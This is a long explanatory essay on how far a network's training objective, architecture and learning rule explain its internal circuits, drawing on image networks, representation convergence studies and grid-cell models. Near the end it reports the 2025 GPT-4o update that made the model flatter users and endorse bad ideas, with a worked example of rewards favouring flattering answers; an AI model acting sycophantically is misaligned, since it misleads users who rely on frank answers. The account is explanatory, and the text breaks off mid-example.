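*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same output but have visibly different internals. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Visitors picked the pictures they liked out of fifteen, and the program made variations on the networks behind them, sometimes adding units and connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

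Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, and the resulting picture looks identical to the original.

Since the only inputs are positions in a picture, the researchers could display each hidden unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units form a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with two other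 pictures, and for the skull it remained when they trained networks with the most common activation function.

This is good evidence that an architecture and a perfect score do not determine a network's internal organisation. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent, because the learning rule was not the only difference. The visitors to Picbreeder had no target picture in mind, and their networks grew as they went along. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed target contributes at least as much to the disorder as gradient descent does, and they expect evolutionary methods to produce the same disorder when given a fixed target. The comparison also has a selection effect, because the skull became the target after an evolved network had already produced it, so it was bound to suit that network's way of building pictures.

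Their evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 instead of 9 all three times. It may have had separate mechanisms for adding different things, but six trials of one sum don't rule out many other explanations.

### Architectures that compute the same function

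Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks never learned to copy, which shows that architecture can determine whether a network acquires an ability. Among architectures that succeed, the choice often matters less than one might expect. Simon and colleagues mention the long debate over whether transformers or convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, are better at vision. The two perform about equally well when researchers match the computing power, the data and the rest of the training setup.

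Models with equal scores can compute different functions, as the share-price forecasts show, so identical outputs would be stronger evidence. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly identical outputs from different models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. If the generating program adds no further randomness, the starting noise fully determines the image a given model produces. Several models trained on the same small photographs turned the same starting noise into almost the same image, even though some were convolutional networks called U-Nets, one was a transformer, and their training procedures also differed.

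For small training sets, an exact explanation exists. The best possible guess at the clean image is an average of the training images, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced the noisy one. Suppose there are only two training images, each a single pixel, with values 0 and 10. If the noisy value is 4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the odds are about 3 to 1 that the original was 0, so the best guess is about 2.5. This calculation doesn't depend on the network, so any architecture flexible enough to reach the lowest loss will compute the same function. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that trained models came close to it, and such models only reproduce their training images.

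With larger training sets, the models can no longer memorise every image. Their agreement with one another falls and then returns, and by then they are producing new images. The formula cannot explain this later agreement, because the models no longer follow it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues believe the models have all learned the distribution the photographs came from. But many functions would fit the training images about equally well, so the architectures must also have similar inductive biases, which is how Simon and colleagues interpret the result. Recent theories that assume a preference for local patterns predict the behaviour of diffusion models quite accurately.

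The agreement seems to depend on the type of model and its objective. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested two older kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, and did not find it in either. Where the agreement holds, the objective and the data explain a great deal of the function and the architecture explains little. But a convolutional network and a transformer are made of different parts, so they cannot produce the same image with the same circuit.

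### Whether representations converge

Networks with different architectures might still represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some process images and others text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then measured how similarly the two kinds of model arranged the same items in their representations. Better language models matched the vision models more closely.

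The result depends on the measure used. Mutual nearest neighbours, a simple measure, counts how many of each item's ten closest items in one model are also among its ten closest in the other. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA tends to rise with model size even when the models being compared have no real similarity. When a model has many activations and the researcher has few items, two unrelated sets of activations will overlap by chance, and the overlap grows with the number of activations. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a high score. The number of activations affects the neighbour measure less.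 With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, two unrelated models will share 10/1,023 of their neighbours on average, or about 1 per cent, however many activations they have.

Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows what scores chance can produce. The threshold is the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed, and the calibrated score is

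(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances or the overall arrangement.

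In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison mixes up two differences. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they used a global measure that ignores exact distances. They linked all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length (a minimum spanning tree) and counted the links that two models share. This measure also kept rising with capability after calibration.

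The tree captures less global structure than it might seem to, because it always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Two models that agree only about nearest neighbours would therefore get a fairly high score.

The evidence about distances is more convincing. You and colleagues gave each shared link less credit the more its relative length differed between the models. In their most tolerant version, a link that is twice as long in one model gets half credit. In a stricter one, a 1 per cent difference reduces the credit to about 0.37. The trend with capability weakened as the requirement became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. The strictest version is too strict to be very informative, since a 1 per cent difference leaves almost no credit, but the trend was already weakening in the less strict versions.

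The two groups disagree about scale, but they agree that models are more consistent in which things they represent as alike than in how alike they represent them. This narrows the possible circuits only a little. The four two-weight networks at the start of this section all place the inputs 1, 2 and 3 in the same order with the same neighbours, but have different weights.

### What the random seed changes

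Yamins and Nayebi discuss an experiment on image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. At each layer, a linear formula could quite accurately convert one network's weighted sums into another's. The match was much worse after each unit applied its fixed function, but the next layer's weights restored it. Yamins and Nayebi take this to mean that each layer's weights filter out much of what is peculiar to the seed and pass on what is needed for the task.

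The most systematic measurements come from small recurrent networks. Huang, Singh and colleagues trained 3,400 of them, with 50 seeds per condition, in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025). Solution degeneracy means that networks solve the same task equally well in different ways. The four tasks were to remember the last signal on each of several channels, to compare two pulses separated by a delay, to generate waves of a given frequency, and to keep track of a position from speed and direction. Training stopped when a network reached a fixed low error, so all the networks for a task performed about equally well.

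Huang and colleagues then compared the networks' behaviour, activity and weights. For behaviour, they tested the networks on longer delays or trials than those in training and measured how much the errors varied. For activity, they fitted a formula to how each network's activity changes over time and compared the formulas. For weights, they looked for the numbering of units that made each pair of networks most alike and measured the difference that remained, because renumbering a network's units changes its list of weights but not what it computes. A network with 128 units has about 10<sup>215</sup> such renumberings.

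| What increased | Activity over time | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | more alike | more different | more alike |
| Feature learning | more alike | more different | more different |
| Size of the network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty for complex or numerous connections | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The first row supports Cao and Yamins's claim that harder tasks leave fewer solutions, but only for activity and behaviour. The networks' weights differed more on harder tasks, probably because those tasks require larger weight changes, and larger changes from different starting weights can produce larger differences between the trained networks.

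Feature learning means that a network builds new internal features instead of relying on those its random starting weights provide. The two-weight network can do either. If it starts at (10, 0), gradient descent with tiny steps takes it to about (10.00, 0.20), so the first weight stays close to its random starting value and almost all the change is in the second. Networks that learn this way depend heavily on their seeds, which explains why less feature learning made activity more varied. This also complicates the result about size, because larger networks tend to do less feature learning unless engineers compensate. Huang and colleagues found that size makes networks more alike only when they held feature learning constant.

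These results have limits. Most of the experiments made the task harder by using more channels at once, which is only one kind of difficulty. When the researchers compared representations with a standard measure that ignores how activity unfolds over time, the four changes no longer had the same effects. An average distance also cannot show whether the networks vary continuously or fall into distinct types.

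Turner (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found that solutions to each of several tasks fell into a handful of groups, and that networks that behaved alike in training could behave differently when tested outside the training conditions. In a network with only two units, the type of solution could be traced to the initial connections. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that in networks trained to produce several rhythms, the units behind the slowest rhythm remained relatively independent of the others in most training runs, while other parts of the internal structure varied.

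### How far a recipe narrows the set of circuits

Recipes differ in how much they leave to chance. In the two-weight network, the range of the starting weights determines whether the recipe can explain the internals. If an engineer draws both starting weights at random between −0.1 and 0.1 and uses gradient descent with tiny steps, the difference w<sub>1</sub>² − w<sub>2</sub>² stays within 0.01 of zero. Nearly every run will end with both weights between 1.412 and 1.416, or both between −1.416 and −1.412. The objective allows infinitely many pairs of weights, and this recipe narrows them to approximately two, which differ only in sign. If the engineer instead draws the starting weights between −2 and 2, the first weight can end anywhere from 0.91 to 2.20 or from −2.20 to −0.91.

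No one can do this calculation for a large network, so researchers have to estimate the variation by training the same recipe several times. If a recipe produces an alternative circuit in one run out of five, a researcher who trains one network has an 80 per cent chance of missing it. With ten networks the chance falls to 11 per cent, and with the 50 that Huang and colleagues used it is about 1 in 70,000. The study of rhythms also recommends repeated runs, because only they can separate features of the mechanism from features of a single run.

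The experiments so far suggest that a recipe and its data fix a capable network's outputs on familiar inputs fairly closely, its similarities between inputs less closely, and its individual weights hardly at all. This ordering is tentative, because the evidence for each part comes from a different kind of network. Circuits are fixed less closely than outputs but more closely than weights. Different runs may well learn the same algorithm but implement it in different parts of the network, as Hu and colleagues' cases suggest, but sometimes the algorithm varies too. For example, researchers have found two algorithms for clock arithmetic in small transformers, and Turner's handful of solution types is a similar case. For such tasks, the recipe can at best determine a short list of possible circuits and how often each one forms.

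## How well the proposal works for brains

Neuroscientists have to work out a brain's objectives, architecture and learning rules before they can use them as explanations, and they know some of these far better than others.

Neuroscientists know most about the brain's architecture, because they can see it. They trace some connections between neurons under a microscope and estimate others from the timing of the neurons' electrical pulses. A pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex, receives signals from earlier stages of processing near its cell body and signals from later stages on the far branches of its dendrites, the tree-like extensions that collect its inputs. Neuroscientists can also measure single connections growing stronger or weaker with experience, but they can't observe an objective this way and have to infer it.

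### Objectives that nobody wrote down

Brains almost certainly have some objectives. For example, a thirsty animal acts to bring the water in its body back to a level that evolution set. Evolution selects for the number of surviving offspring, but neurons can't measure that, so any objective inside the brain can only be a stand-in for it. Thirst also doesn't explain what a visual area learns about edges and faces.

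*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) proposed that the brain optimises many cost functions (another name for losses), which differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops. This is plausible, but it makes the objectives harder to identify, because a theorist who can give every area its own objective, and change it with age, could fit almost any recording. The method of Chalk and colleagues, which infers an objective from a network's activity, offers some protection against this. The inferred objective predicts how the activity should change when the surroundings or the wiring change, and an objective that merely redescribed the original recordings would probably get those predictions wrong.

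There may also be no objective to find. Richards and colleagues accept that a plasticity rule, the biologists' term for a learning rule, may not follow the gradient of any objective. Two weights are enough to show the possibilities. At each step, the weights change by a tiny fraction of the amounts in this table:

| Change in w<sub>1</sub> | Change in w<sub>2</sub> | Path of the weights | Relation to an objective |
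|---|---|---|---|
| −w<sub>1</sub> | −w<sub>2</sub> | straight to zero | follows the gradient of ½(w<sub>1</sub>² + w<sub>2</sub>²) |
| −w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub> | w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub> | spiral into zero | lowers the same quantity but follows no gradient |
| −w<sub>2</sub> | w<sub>1</sub> | endless circle | lowers nothing |

If a rule follows a gradient, raising w<sub>2</sub> must affect the change in w<sub>1</sub> by the same amount as raising w<sub>1</sub> affects the change in w<sub>2</sub>. The spiral rule breaks this condition because the two effects are −1 and +1. It still brings the weights steadily closer to zero, so an objective explains where they end but not the path they take. The circular rule returns the weights to their starting point, so no quantity that depends only on the weights can fall throughout the loop. A recipe explanation of such a system would have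 to omit the objective.

A rule of this kind could still be useful to an animal. A newly hatched gosling learns to follow the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. But the gosling has no error to correct, and it will follow a person just as readily if it sees one first.

### Why backpropagation looks implausible in a brain

If some part of the brain follows a gradient, it faces the credit assignment problem, and neuroscientists doubt that it could use backpropagation. The two-weight network that multiplies its weights shows why. For the input 1, the slope of the loss for the first weight was 2e × w<sub>2</sub>, where e is the error. The correct change to the first connection therefore depends on the strength of the second, which belongs to a different cell. A computer can look up that strength, but neurons send their pulses in one direction, so a brain would need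 a separate set of backward connections whose strengths matched the forward ones.

The backward weights may not need to match the forward weights exactly. In 2016 Lillicrap and colleagues found that fixed, random backward connections can be enough to train modest networks, because the forward weights gradually align with them. But each neuron still needs its own error signal and has to keep it separate from the signals it is processing. Backpropagation separates the two in time by finishing the forward computation before starting the backward one. Researchers have long considered this implausible for a cortex that works continuously.

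A brain could avoid the problem by broadcasting a single signal to every cell. Dopamine works roughly like this when it reinforces an action that has just led to a reward. In an article by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the MIT neuroscientist Mark Harnett calls such learning inefficient because all the neurons and connections get the same signal, whatever each one contributed. The alternative is a vectorized signal, in which each neuron gets its own. Some theorists suggest that the cortex separates teaching signals from ordinary ones by place instead of time, and receives the teaching signals on dendrites far from the cell body.

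### An experiment in which the objective is known

This idea is hard to test because nobody knows what an individual neuron contributes to a task like playing the piano, so nobody knows what its teaching signal should be. Harnett's group solved this problem by choosing the objective themselves. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025; published in *Nature* in February 2026), Francioni, Tang and colleagues connected a few neurons in a mouse's brain to a picture on a screen.

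The researchers selected eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of each mouse and divided them at random into two equal groups, P+ and P−. A fluorescent protein showed how active each neuron was. A computer subtracted the average activity of P− from that of P+ and used the difference to set the angle of a striped pattern. If the difference reached a target within 28 seconds, the stripes became horizontal and the mouse received sugar water. The researchers set the target so that the mouse's ordinary activity would reach it about half the time.

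This arrangement makes the correct teaching signals easy to calculate. The error is the target minus the difference between the groups. With four neurons in each group, the slope of the squared error is −error/2 for every P+ neuron and +error/2 for every P− neuron. Signals that solve credit assignment should therefore have opposite signs in the two groups, whereas a broadcast signal would be the same in both.

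All six mice improved over two weeks, mainly because their P− neurons became quieter while their P+ neurons stayed about as active. The researchers also compared activity in each neuron's far dendrite with activity near its cell body. Because the two are usually active together, the researchers fitted a straight line predicting the size of the dendrite's response from the cell body's, then measured how far each response was above or below the line. Using these deviations from just before a trial ended, a simple classifier correctly classified trials as successes or failures 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

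The deviations also differed between the groups. In P+ neurons, the dendrites responded relatively strongly while the error was falling, and in P− neurons while it was rising. This difference appeared in all six mice and remained when the researchers considered only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods. When they used light in other mice to switch on inhibitory cells that quieten the far dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

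This is good evidence that cortical neurons receive signals suited to their own role in a task, but much weaker evidence for backpropagation. By the formula above, a P+ neuron should be pushed in the same direction as long as the difference is below the target, but the signals Francioni and colleagues recorded followed whether the error was rising or falling. They note that their results could also fit target propagation, a learning rule that sends each neuron a desired level of activity instead of a slope. They do not know where the signals come from, or how much the signals change connections rather than help with the mouse's next move.

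The task also left out the hardest part of credit assignment, which is adjusting neurons that affect the result only through many others. Backpropagation is needed for those neurons, but the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly. Some neurons outside the two groups had similar signals if their activity was correlated with P+ or P−, but this doesn't show that they contributed to the result. The inhibition experiment also has an alternative explanation. Switching on the inhibitory cells made the neurons active less often, and although the researchers recalibrated the target to allow for this, a general loss of activity might still have impaired learning.

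### The case of grid cells

In most of the brain, experimenters can't control the objective this way. Theorists instead guess a recipe, train a network with it and see whether the network comes to resemble the brain. They have tried this most thoroughly with grid cells, which neuroscientists discovered in rats in 2005. A grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, whose place cells each fire at one or a few places.

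Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, list four facts that a theory should explain:

- The firing places form a hexagonal lattice.
- Grid cells come in groups called modules, and all the cells in a module share one lattice, shifted by different amounts but not rotated.
- Each animal has a handful of modules with different lattices.
- Some cells, called conjunctive cells, fire on the lattice only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

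The leading proposal for the objective of grid cells is path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its movements. Experiments on animals support this. For example, when researchers removed a type of receptor from the region behind the hippocampus in mice, grid cells lost their pattern while other spatial cells kept theirs, and the mice got worse at path integration. This shows that grid cells are used for path integration, but it doesn't explain why they fire in a hexagonal pattern.

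#### Training networks to find their way

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on path integration. The network received a simulated animal's movements and was trained to output the activity of 256 artificial place cells and 12 artificial head-direction cells. Some of its units developed hexagonal firing patterns like those of grid cells in the brain, although the objective did not specify them. This looked like a success for recipe explanations, since an objective had apparently produced a known feature of the brain.

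Other researchers soon found that the objective alone was not enough to produce hexagons. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, retrained a similar network with different settings of the learning rule. They got hexagons only when the step size was small and they strictly limited the size of the gradients. With other settings, the patterns were closer to squares. They also found grid-like units in a network that had no memory and estimated its position from pictures of the room, so it could not have been integrating a path.

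In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation that depends on the place cells the network has to reproduce. They gave each place cell a surround by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one, so that its activity rises at the centre of its field and dips below zero in a ring around it.

Any bump can be written as a sum of waves. If the narrow bump has width σ, the wide one has width 2σ and the two have equal totals, the strength of the waves at frequency k is proportional to

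e<sup>−σ²k²/2</sup> − e<sup>−2σ²k²</sup>

This is zero at k = 0 and largest when the wavelength is about 6.5σ. The network can therefore reproduce much of its target with waves of roughly that length running in several directions.

Hexagonal patterns arise because firing rates cannot be negative. Two perpendicular waves of height 1 add up to a square lattice with values from −2 to 2, while three waves at 120 degrees form a hexagonal lattice with values from −1.5 to 3. Removing the negative values requires adding a constant of 2 standard deviations to the square lattice but only 1.22 to the hexagonal one, so the hexagonal pattern wastes less activity. In a later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, the same group reported that trained networks fitted brain recordings better than hand-designed models did.

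#### The objection

In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete replied in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that the hexagons came from the modelling choices, not from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, optimiser, target and many other settings. They counted a network as successful at path integration if it estimated its position to within 10 centimetres in a room 2.2 metres wide, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a high enough grid score.

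Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had grid cells. No grid cells appeared when the target was a pair of coordinates or simple place cells without surrounds. Even the right kind of surround did not always produce grid cells. In one search of the settings for which Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts lattices, only one of 1,086 networks had higher grid scores than the networks with the special target. Two others that differed from it only in their random seed did not.

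The earlier papers described the target as a difference of two bumps of equal height, but their code made the bumps' totals equal instead. In the formula above, equal heights make the wide bump's term four times as large as the narrow bump's, so the strongest component is at k = 0, which is a uniform background with no lattice. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target the papers described, they got no grids.

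Schaeffer and colleagues also found that almost every network with grids had only one module, and that the width of the artificial place cells determined its spacing. A researcher could get any spacing by choosing the width, so the spacing is not a prediction. Real place cells vary in size and shape and lack the surround that the artificial ones have. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that these models would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if nobody had known about them.

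The share of networks with grids depends on which settings the researchers chose to try, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. They concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, which should have favoured grids. But a brain has one set of properties, not a random sample of 11,000, and evolution may have selected unusual ones. Dorrell and Whittington similarly argue that a need for fine-tuning is not fatal, "since the brain could simply use these parameters".

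Sorscher and colleagues published a rebuttal. In their theory, grids require the surround and non-negative firing, so networks without these conditions should lack grids. This fairly answers the charge that grids are unpredictable, but they concede by it that path integration alone does not produce them. Their critics published two more replies. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) repeated that researchers had put the grids in by means unrelated to path integration. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) tested the theory's assumptions and concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

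#### Which ingredients are needed

Dorrell and Whittington's review comes closer to settling the matter because it compares theories by what each fails to explain. Theories based only on encoding the animal's position accurately can produce hexagons, but not modules. The lattices they predict are rotated by about 30 degrees relative to one another, which nobody has observed in animals.

The modules make sense if the code also has to support path integration. In a corridor with 15 positions, numbered 0 to 14, one module could have three cells and repeat every three positions, and another could have five cells and repeat every five. At position 7, cell 1 is active in the first module and cell 2 in the second, counting from zero. Each position has a different pair of active cells, so eight cells can distinguish all 15 positions, whereas eight ordinary place cells could distinguish only eight.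 A step to the right moves the activity one cell along in each module, wherever the animal is. If each cell fired at an irregular set of places, the network would have to learn the effect of a step separately for every combination of active cells.

Reading such a code requires a nonlinear operation. The sum of the two active cells is 2 at position 7, but it is also 1 at six other positions that share one of those cells. Something like a threshold has to pick out the pair. Dorrell and Whittington argue that many models produced only one module because their losses were, in effect, linear. Those losses kept rewarding a network for moving the codes of two positions further apart even when the two were already easy to distinguish. Their own loss contains the factor

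e<sup>−d²/2σ²</sup>

where d is the distance between the codes of two positions. The factor is 1 when the codes are identical and 0.01 when d is 3σ, so there is almost nothing left to gain from separating them further.

They then searched for the best code under each combination of requirements. In every case, activity could not be negative and its overall size was fixed. When neurons were scarce, they found:

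| Loss | Position coding only | Position coding and path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | place cells | one module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | place cells with several irregular fields | several modules of grid cells |

When there were more neurons than positions to distinguish, all four combinations led to place cells. Grid cells are therefore the best code only when neurons are limited. The number of neurons is part of the architecture, so the objective alone does not explain the modules.

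This is the clearest success of recipe explanations in neuroscience, though it has weaknesses. Dorrell and Whittington have their own theory in the field they are reviewing, and the only two models they know of that derive several modules both use the loss that Dorrell and colleagues introduced. Schaeffer and colleagues, the sharpest critics of the earlier models, produced the second of these, so they have a working recipe too. The theories also nearly always predict dense, regular lattices in spaces with other numbers of dimensions, but when animals move through three dimensions, the places where the cells fire appear to be scattered irregularly.

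#### The right pattern from the wrong circuit

No trained model has yet explained the conjunctive cells. In continuous attractor networks, a type of model that theorists designed by hand, these cells move activity across the module as the animal moves across the floor. Each ordinary grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice. A conjunctive cell for eastward movement is most active when the animal heads east, and it excites the grid cell whose lattice is shifted slightly to the east. Estimates of real connections, based on the timing of the cells' pulses, match this arrangement.

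Trained recurrent networks track position differently. They rely on units that fire in parallel bands, and they can still path-integrate after researchers remove their grid cells. According to an analysis that Dorrell and Whittington describe, such a network divides two-dimensional movement into two one-dimensional problems and solves each with band-like units. It then builds grid cells from the results because its loss rewards having grid cells. The models that do produce several modules use a different set of weights for each movement and have no cells that represent movement, so they don't test whether a network would divide movement this way.

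The recipe therefore produced the brain's representation but not its circuit, much as trained networks with similar activity can have different weights. Researchers noticed the difference only because they had studied both circuits. If they had compared only the hexagonal firing patterns, they could have mistaken the trained network for a correct model of the rat's brain.

### What a match with the brain can show

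Grid cells have an unusually distinctive pattern, but in the visual cortex researchers usually measure how well a network's activity predicts the brain's responses to pictures, and many networks do this well. Colin Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 vision models to find out what affects these predictions. They chose groups of models that differed mainly in one respect, such as convolutional networks and transformers trained on the same images. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect, while the architecture and the objective made little difference.

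Conwell and colleagues found that many models with high scores had clearly different representations, so the similar scores do not mean that the networks all converged on one solution. The researchers suspect that the standard methods of linking models to brains are too flexible. The effect of the training images is also hard to fit into the original three-part proposal, which leaves out data.

A short calculation shows how much a match can reveal. Suppose that recipes A and B are both candidates for some part of the brain, and a network trained with recipe A turns out to match the recordings. By Bayes' rule,

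odds of A over B after the match = odds before × P(match | A) / P(match | B)

If a network trained with B would match the brain just as well, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, however close the match is. For grid cells, the fraction is large when B omits path integration and researchers compare whole modules, but it may be close to 1 when they compare only hexagonal firing patterns.

A mismatch is hard to interpret for a related reason. Doerig and colleagues cite the physicist Pierre Duhem's argument that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction depends on a theory and many auxiliary assumptions, so when it fails, any of them may be wrong. If a path-integrating network has no grid cells, the objective might be wrong, but so might the target, the activation function or the step size. Doerig and colleagues conclude that researchers should usually respond to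 a failed prediction by improving their models rather than giving up on neural networks as models of the brain. Similarly, when a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before they questioned Newton's laws.

That is reasonable as long as the repairs lead to correct new predictions. Work on grid cells has had some success at this. Dorrell and colleagues used the requirements that produce modules to predict that the lattices of successive modules are at small angles to each other, and measurements agree. But the main features of grid cells were known long before any network reproduced them, and Dorrell and Whittington write that agreement took "a decade of intense arguments".

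Intervening on a brain can separate the objective, architecture and learning rule in ways that comparing it with a trained network cannot. Francioni and colleagues had connected the neurons to the screen themselves, so they knew which way each neuron's activity should change and could study the learning rule without having to guess the objective. The drawback of this approach is that the task was artificial and depended on at most ten neurons, while a rat's grid system has tens of thousands.

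## Whether a transformer's training is fully known

Engineers who train a transformer know its objective because they wrote it into the training program, and they also choose the architecture and learning rule. Simon and colleagues compare this to being given a system's equations of motion, which scientists in most fields have to infer from observations.

The case that recipe explanations suit transformers better than brains rests on three claims: people have written down every component of the recipe, researchers can record everything that happens during training, and they can repeat the training with one component changed. All three claims hold for a small model that a researcher trains from scratch, but they are more doubtful for the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Even where they hold, the recipe may leave much of what a model has learned unexplained.

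### Advantages over neuroscience

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, studies the insides of neural networks. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah listed six reasons why this is easier than studying brains:

- Researchers can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and the units will be unchanged if they come back later.
- They can read off all the weights, whereas even a complete map of a brain's connections would not show how strong each one is.
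- Convolutional networks use the same weights all over an image, so they have far fewer distinct units. Human V1 has about 150 million neurons, but the early layers of one much-studied network have only about 1,000 distinct units.
- Researchers can start with random noise and adjust it until it activates a unit strongly. Whatever appears in the resulting image is there because it activated the unit.
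- They can switch off units, set activations to chosen values or edit single weights.
- Many laboratories can study the same network, whereas each brain has its own neurons and researchers soon lose access to them.

Some of these carry over to transformers better than others. For example, a researcher can adjust a pixel gradually but not a token, because tokens are discrete.

All six are also advantages for studying a finished network. They would help someone who had the weights but knew nothing about the training, so they mainly support circuit explanations. Recipe explanations need similar advantages for studying the training itself.

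Olah made the comparison again in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a neuroscience conference. A neuroscientist who was there, writing in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), agreed that researchers can freeze and reset a language model and run far more controlled experiments on it than on a mouse. But the writer thought Olah had misjudged the audience. Many of them want to understand brains in particular, and artificial networks differ from brains in fundamental ways. So even if recipe explanations work well for transformers, neuroscientists may not learn much about brains from them.

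### What researchers actually record

A training program could save every weight after every step, but this is rarely practical. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Saving it after each of 500,000 steps would take 100 petabytes, and saving the gradients would double that. Developers therefore keep occasional snapshots, such as the 154 for Pythia-6.9B. Recovering the steps in between requires rerunning them exactly, which anyone can do for OPEN-1B but not for most models.

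Outsiders usually have much less than this. One of the best-documented models is Olmo 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025 with its training data, code and snapshots from successive stages of training. At the other extreme, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* describes the model's pre-training data as a large and diverse collection that includes web documents, code, images, audio and video. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that can use data on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving. These descriptions don't contain enough detail for anyone to reconstruct the data or the objective.

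The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

A developer can also publish a model's weights and keep the training data private. Researchers then have nearly all the advantages Olah lists but cannot study the training. With a fully closed model such as GPT-4, they are in much the same position as neuroscientists, who have to work backwards from the result to guess how it was produced.

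### Objectives that are partly networks

The developers of a closed model do have its recipe, but the objective may still be hard for them to understand. The next-token loss is a short formula. The usual objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback looks short too:

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers of the current model and those of the model that entered this stage. The number β sets how heavily the engineers penalise it. If training succeeded completely, each answer would have the probability

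p<sub>new</sub>(answer) ∝ p<sub>start</sub>(answer) × e<sup>reward/β</sup>

Suppose the starting model is three times as likely to give a frank answer as a flattering one, and the flattering answer's reward is higher by 1. If β is 0.5, the odds of the flattering answer rise by a factor of e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, so the new model is about 2.5 times as likely to give the flattering answer as the frank one.

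Two terms in this formula, the starting model and the reward model, are themselves neural networks. The reward model scores the answers and may have billions of weights. The whole objective would have to include both sets of weights, so it is no longer compact in Lillicrap and Kording's sense. The problem is smaller when software checks the answers to mathematics questions, because people can read the checking program.

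#### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In May, the company explained that its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and that engineers choose how much weight each one gets. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

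A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two reward signals score a frank answer and a flattering one:

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

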